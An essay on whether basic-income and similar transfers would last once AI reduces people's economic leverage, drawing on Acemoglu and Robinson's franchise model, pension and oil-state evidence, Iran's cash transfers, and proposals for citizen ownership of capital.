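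*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because of elections and partly because they could not function without their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would gain little from educating its people or listening to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that relies on them cannot badly mistreat their families. Replacing soldiers and police with surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would remove both limits. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, ordinary people might find the law too complex to use. People's influence could shrink without a coup or an AI revolt, even if elections continued and most people grew richer.

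Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil, which in many countries has paid for governments that neglect their people. They argue that powerful institutions invest in people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, and that AI will weaken both motives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stopped while people still did a good share of the work, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

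### Transfers that stop when the danger passes

The theory behind the worry is older than the AI debate. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poor people who would then tax them. In their model, a ruling elite stops sharing its wealth once the danger of revolt passes, so the answer depends on q, the chance in any year that the poor are organised well enough to revolt. If q is high, the poor can expect payments often enough to accept them. If q is low, they do better to revolt while they can, unless the elite gives them the vote, which they will still have in years when they can't revolt.

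This would explain why Bismarck's Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got social insurance without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, works out how much an elite would keep paying in quiet years if the poor punished any default by revolting at the next opportunity. Leaving out the economic cost of taxation, the largest such payment is

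dq / (1 − dq) × [Y / (1 − d(1 − q)) − H]

Here Y is the elite's yearly income, H is what it pays in a dangerous year, and d is the discount factor. The table uses Y = 100, H = 30 and d = 0.9.

| Yearly chance that people could revolt | Largest payment that lasts in quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 5% | 31 |
| 2% | 15 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 |

If the chance of revolt is 5% or more, the elite can credibly promise to pay the full 30 every year. At 1%, it would pay only 8. A revolt would already cost the elite everything, so a larger penalty can't make up for the lower chance, and if AI made revolt nearly impossible, the payment would fall towards zero.

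The elite can also choose repression. Suppose democracy would cost it 25 a year for ever, or 250 in today's money, while repression costs 40 in a dangerous year, and one year in ten is dangerous. Starting from a dangerous year, repressing whenever there is danger costs a total of 76 in today's money, so the elite represses. Cheaper surveillance would lower that figure. In Acemoglu's model, greater inequality also favours repression, because a democratic majority would tax the rich more heavily.

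Historians and economists still disagree about the British evidence. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson also corrected their paper's first proposition, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, but Acemoglu's later lectures keep the result that rare threats make promises less credible. For AI, the more doubtful step is their assumption that an elite cannot take the vote back. They defend it by saying that excluding people becomes harder once political parties exist. Excluding them might be much easier for a government that no longer needed their work.

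### Pensions and the people who pay for them

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) reply that this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the old. Taxpayers sustain these payments by enforcing the rules on one another. A rich person who cheats faces a legal system funded by all the other taxpayers, and each of them pays partly because they would face the same treatment if they cheated. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop the owners of an automated economy from keeping up such an arrangement indefinitely.

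Pensions are the best evidence on whether such payments would last. Rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions. Social Security, the American system, pays out about $1.6 trillion a year, and its payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Its recipients have weak legal rights. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of Ephram Nestor, an immigrant it had deported for past membership of the Communist Party, and held that workers have no property right in future benefits. Voters have protected the payments instead. When the system nearly ran out of money in 1983, Congress raised the pension age only for people who were then about 45 or younger.

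Other groups on Trammell and Ho's list have done worse. Between April 2015 and April 2019, Britain raised its basic state pension from £115.95 to £129.20 a week, while the main unemployment benefit for adults over 25 stayed at £73.10. In 2017 it also cut payments by about £29 a week for many new claimants who were out of work because of illness or disability. The US federal government has given states the same $16.5 billion a year for cash aid to poor families since 1996, and inflation has since cut its value by about half.

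All these people could vote, but old people vote in larger numbers. Nearly every taxpayer also expects to become old, so a worker who defends pensions is defending a future income. Most workers don't expect to become destitute, so they have less personal reason to defend aid to the poor. A basic income would have some of the pension's protection because everyone would receive it, and its recipients would outnumber pensioners several times over. But the owners of AI companies would never expect to need it, and people who had never worked could not say that they had paid for it.

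Pensioners also live in a society that needs their children and grandchildren as workers. Their case shows that a working majority will support a large minority that does not work. Trammell and Ho's argument depends on the stronger claim that a small minority of owners would go on supporting everyone else, which no country has tested.

### Oil wealth and democracy

Oil states come closest to a test, because their governments can fund themselves with money that few citizens help to earn. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that, among countries under authoritarian rule in 1960 or at independence, none with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic. It also cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

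One explanation is that governments face fewer demands when they collect little tax. Ross describes Laura Paler's field experiment in an Indonesian district, where people monitored officials more closely after a treatment about taxation but not after one about a windfall.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also favour dictatorship. When they followed countries back to 1800 and compared each with itself over time, the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had taken most of the profits until developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so earlier governments had no windfall to live on. When they allowed the effect of oil to differ after 1980, the link returned in Haber and Menaldo's own data. This is a good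 answer, but it means the finding rests on a few decades and largely on the Middle East and North Africa.

The evidence about existing democracies is much less gloomy. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps to bring down poorer ones. Local studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer. Oil seems to strengthen whoever already governs, which is more worrying in an autocracy than in a democracy like Norway. Oil states have always needed human soldiers and officials, so their record may understate how much AI would strengthen those in power.

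If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger begins when the government itself collects the windfall. That would be a reason to pay people directly or give them their own shares, rather than rely on public funds whose income politicians can spend as they like.

### Payments under threat: Oman, the Gulf and Iran

Some autocracies with oil have treated their people generously. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

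Their explanation is that rulers spend on welfare when an organised movement threatens to take over the central government. Oman's sultan had oil money in the 1960s but spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. As a Marxist rebellion gained ground, his son Qaboos overthrew him in July 1970 with British help. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept raising military spending, since oil paid for both.

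Eibl and Hertog found the same pattern worldwide. Oil-rich countries that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich countries that did not. Separatist rebellions had no such effect, apparently because schools and clinics do little to satisfy people who want their own state.

Oman's welfare spending outlived the rebellion, which the army had defeated by 1976. That counts against the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which payments stop when the danger passes. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to unite around. But that protection also depends on the government fearing unrest, and it would weaken if a government could see unrest coming and prevent it.

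Gulf rulers acted from the same motive during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January. On 17 January, Kuwait's emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, to every citizen, along with free basic food for over a year. On 11 February, Bahrain's king promised each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before a planned protest. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits in two packages in February and March. Oman promised 50,000 jobs after clashes between police and protesters.

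Kuwait said its gift marked the anniversary of its independence, and high oil prices made all these gifts easier to afford. Still, the timing fits the theory closely, as do events in Bahrain, where the protests went ahead anyway. In March, Saudi troops arrived and the government cleared the protesters' camp.

When oil prices fell and there was little street protest, Saudi Arabia took some of the money back. It cut civil servants' allowances in September 2016, then restored them seven months later amid public discontent. In 2020 it ended a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals for state employees and tripled its sales tax to 15%.

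How much a government pays may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it, and that paying people directly prevents conflict best. A government that let payments shrink would therefore risk conflict if people could still fight.

Iran's government did let a payment dwindle. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of petrol, bread and other subsidised goods and began paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. The payments were close to a national basic income, and they made the price rises politically possible. The government put the money into people's bank accounts before prices went up so that they could see what they would receive.

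The payment proved very hard to abolish. In 2014 the government asked better-off families to give it up, and more than 70 million people applied to keep it. But the government never raised the amount to match inflation, so its value fell without anyone having to vote for a cut. By 2021 prices had risen about tenfold, so the payment bought roughly a tenth of what it had at the start and was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate. Alaska's dividend has also shrunk partly because of inflation, though much more slowly.

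Iran's government offered people more money when it needed them to accept a policy change. In November 2019 it raised petrol prices by at least 50% and promised payments to about 60 million people. Protests broke out nationwide, and security forces killed more than 300 people, according to Amnesty International. In 2022, when it ended a subsidy for imported food, it began paying most people 3 million or 4 million rials a month.

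### How lost leverage shrinks the payment

In the self-enforcement condition, T ≤ d × p × L, the largest payment that lasts depends on what the payer stands to lose, L, and on the chance of losing it, p. The table gives the largest monthly payment per resident for d = 0.9. It assumes that everyone could stop working if the government broke its promise, and that L is the full value of the lost work, about $13 trillion a year in American wages and salaries. No real strike would be that large, so this overstates people's power, but it shows how quickly that power would shrink as their work became less needed.

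| Work that people could withdraw in a year | Chance of a strike 50% | Chance of a strike 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $13 trillion | $1,430 | $290 |
| $6.5 trillion | $720 | $140 |
| $2.6 trillion | $290 | $60 |

At today's wages and with a 50% chance of a strike, a basic income of $1,000 a month would last. If AI took over four-fifths of the work, the largest payment that would last would be $290 a month. If surveillance or division among the strikers also cut the chance of a strike to 10%, that limit would be $60. The limit would fall even as the economy grew and the payment became easier to afford.

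Trammell and Ho's reply rests largely on votes, which people keep whether or not they work. A government that cut off 340 million recipients would lose any free election. But those with the most to gain can spend money to weaken voters' influence. In another model from Acemoglu's lectures, a small elite chooses how much to spend on political power. Democracy gives citizens an extra advantage, and the elite raises its spending just enough to cancel it. If the advantage were worth $10 billion of lobbying, five companies would each spend $2 billion more, and they would get their way as often as under a dictatorship.

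In the model, as Olson would expect, the elite wins more often when it has fewer members and more money at stake, as with a handful of AI companies. If the law limits what money can buy in a democracy, citizens keep part of their advantage. The model leaves out a good deal, and democracies tax more than other governments. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, find that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality after taxes.

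Kulveit and colleagues add that voters might still elect politicians, but those politicians might depend on AI systems to write and carry out the laws. Voters who noticed that their payments had shrunk would then find it harder to learn who was responsible. Courts could help only if people could still understand them and afford to use them, and Nestor's case shows that a court may not treat a promised payment as property.

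### Owning the machines

If payments are fragile because recipients have nothing to withhold, giving people some control over capital might help. Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much of this control citizens would have. The table follows their order, and its last column adds the simplest way each income could end.

| Scheme | What citizens control | How the income could end |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners change their minds |
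| Basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes companies | An ordinary law, or inflation |
| Public wealth fund | Their votes, and through the state its votes as a shareholder | A law that redirects the fund's income |
| Capital that people own personally | Their own shares, and the votes attached | The state seizes shares, or companies dilute them |
| Personal capital with switches | Machines that each owner can direct, stop or destroy | The state seizes the machines or disables the switches |

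With a public fund or personal shares, dividends still arrive if a company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the order is not strict. A public fund that votes as one large shareholder might influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each, but personal ownership is harder to undo. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, a protection that Nestor's pension did not have.

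Trammell and Ho present the switches as an illustration of how far control could go, and they warn that building them badly into critical infrastructure would create immense risks. A switch would let owners withhold their machines as strikers withhold their work. Like strikers, owners would lose income while the machines stood idle, and they would have to act together, since one person with a thousandth of a data centre could do little alone. A government that could predict protests could probably predict a coordinated shutdown too.

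New machines would also erode the owners' power. Suppose a country put switches on all its robots and data centres, and its stock of machines then grew by 20% a year. If nobody fitted switches to the new ones, only 16% of the stock would have them after ten years. New share issues would similarly dilute personal shares, as they have diluted the OpenAI Foundation's stake, unless people reinvested part of their dividends or the law gave them part of every new issue.

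Governments could instead pay a basic income and let people buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for handing over the capital directly. People used to living on wages might save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich owners. The last reason bears most directly on whether payments would last. People who buy shares get the dividends but only a tiny part of the political protection their purchase gives everyone, so on their own they would buy too few.

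Any such transfer would be easier to win before AI replaces most work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, workers gained lasting power by demanding the vote while they were a threat, rather than accepting money that would later stop. Workers who still earn $13 trillion a year could demand shares in the same way, but they would have much less leverage once their wages had fallen by four-fifths.
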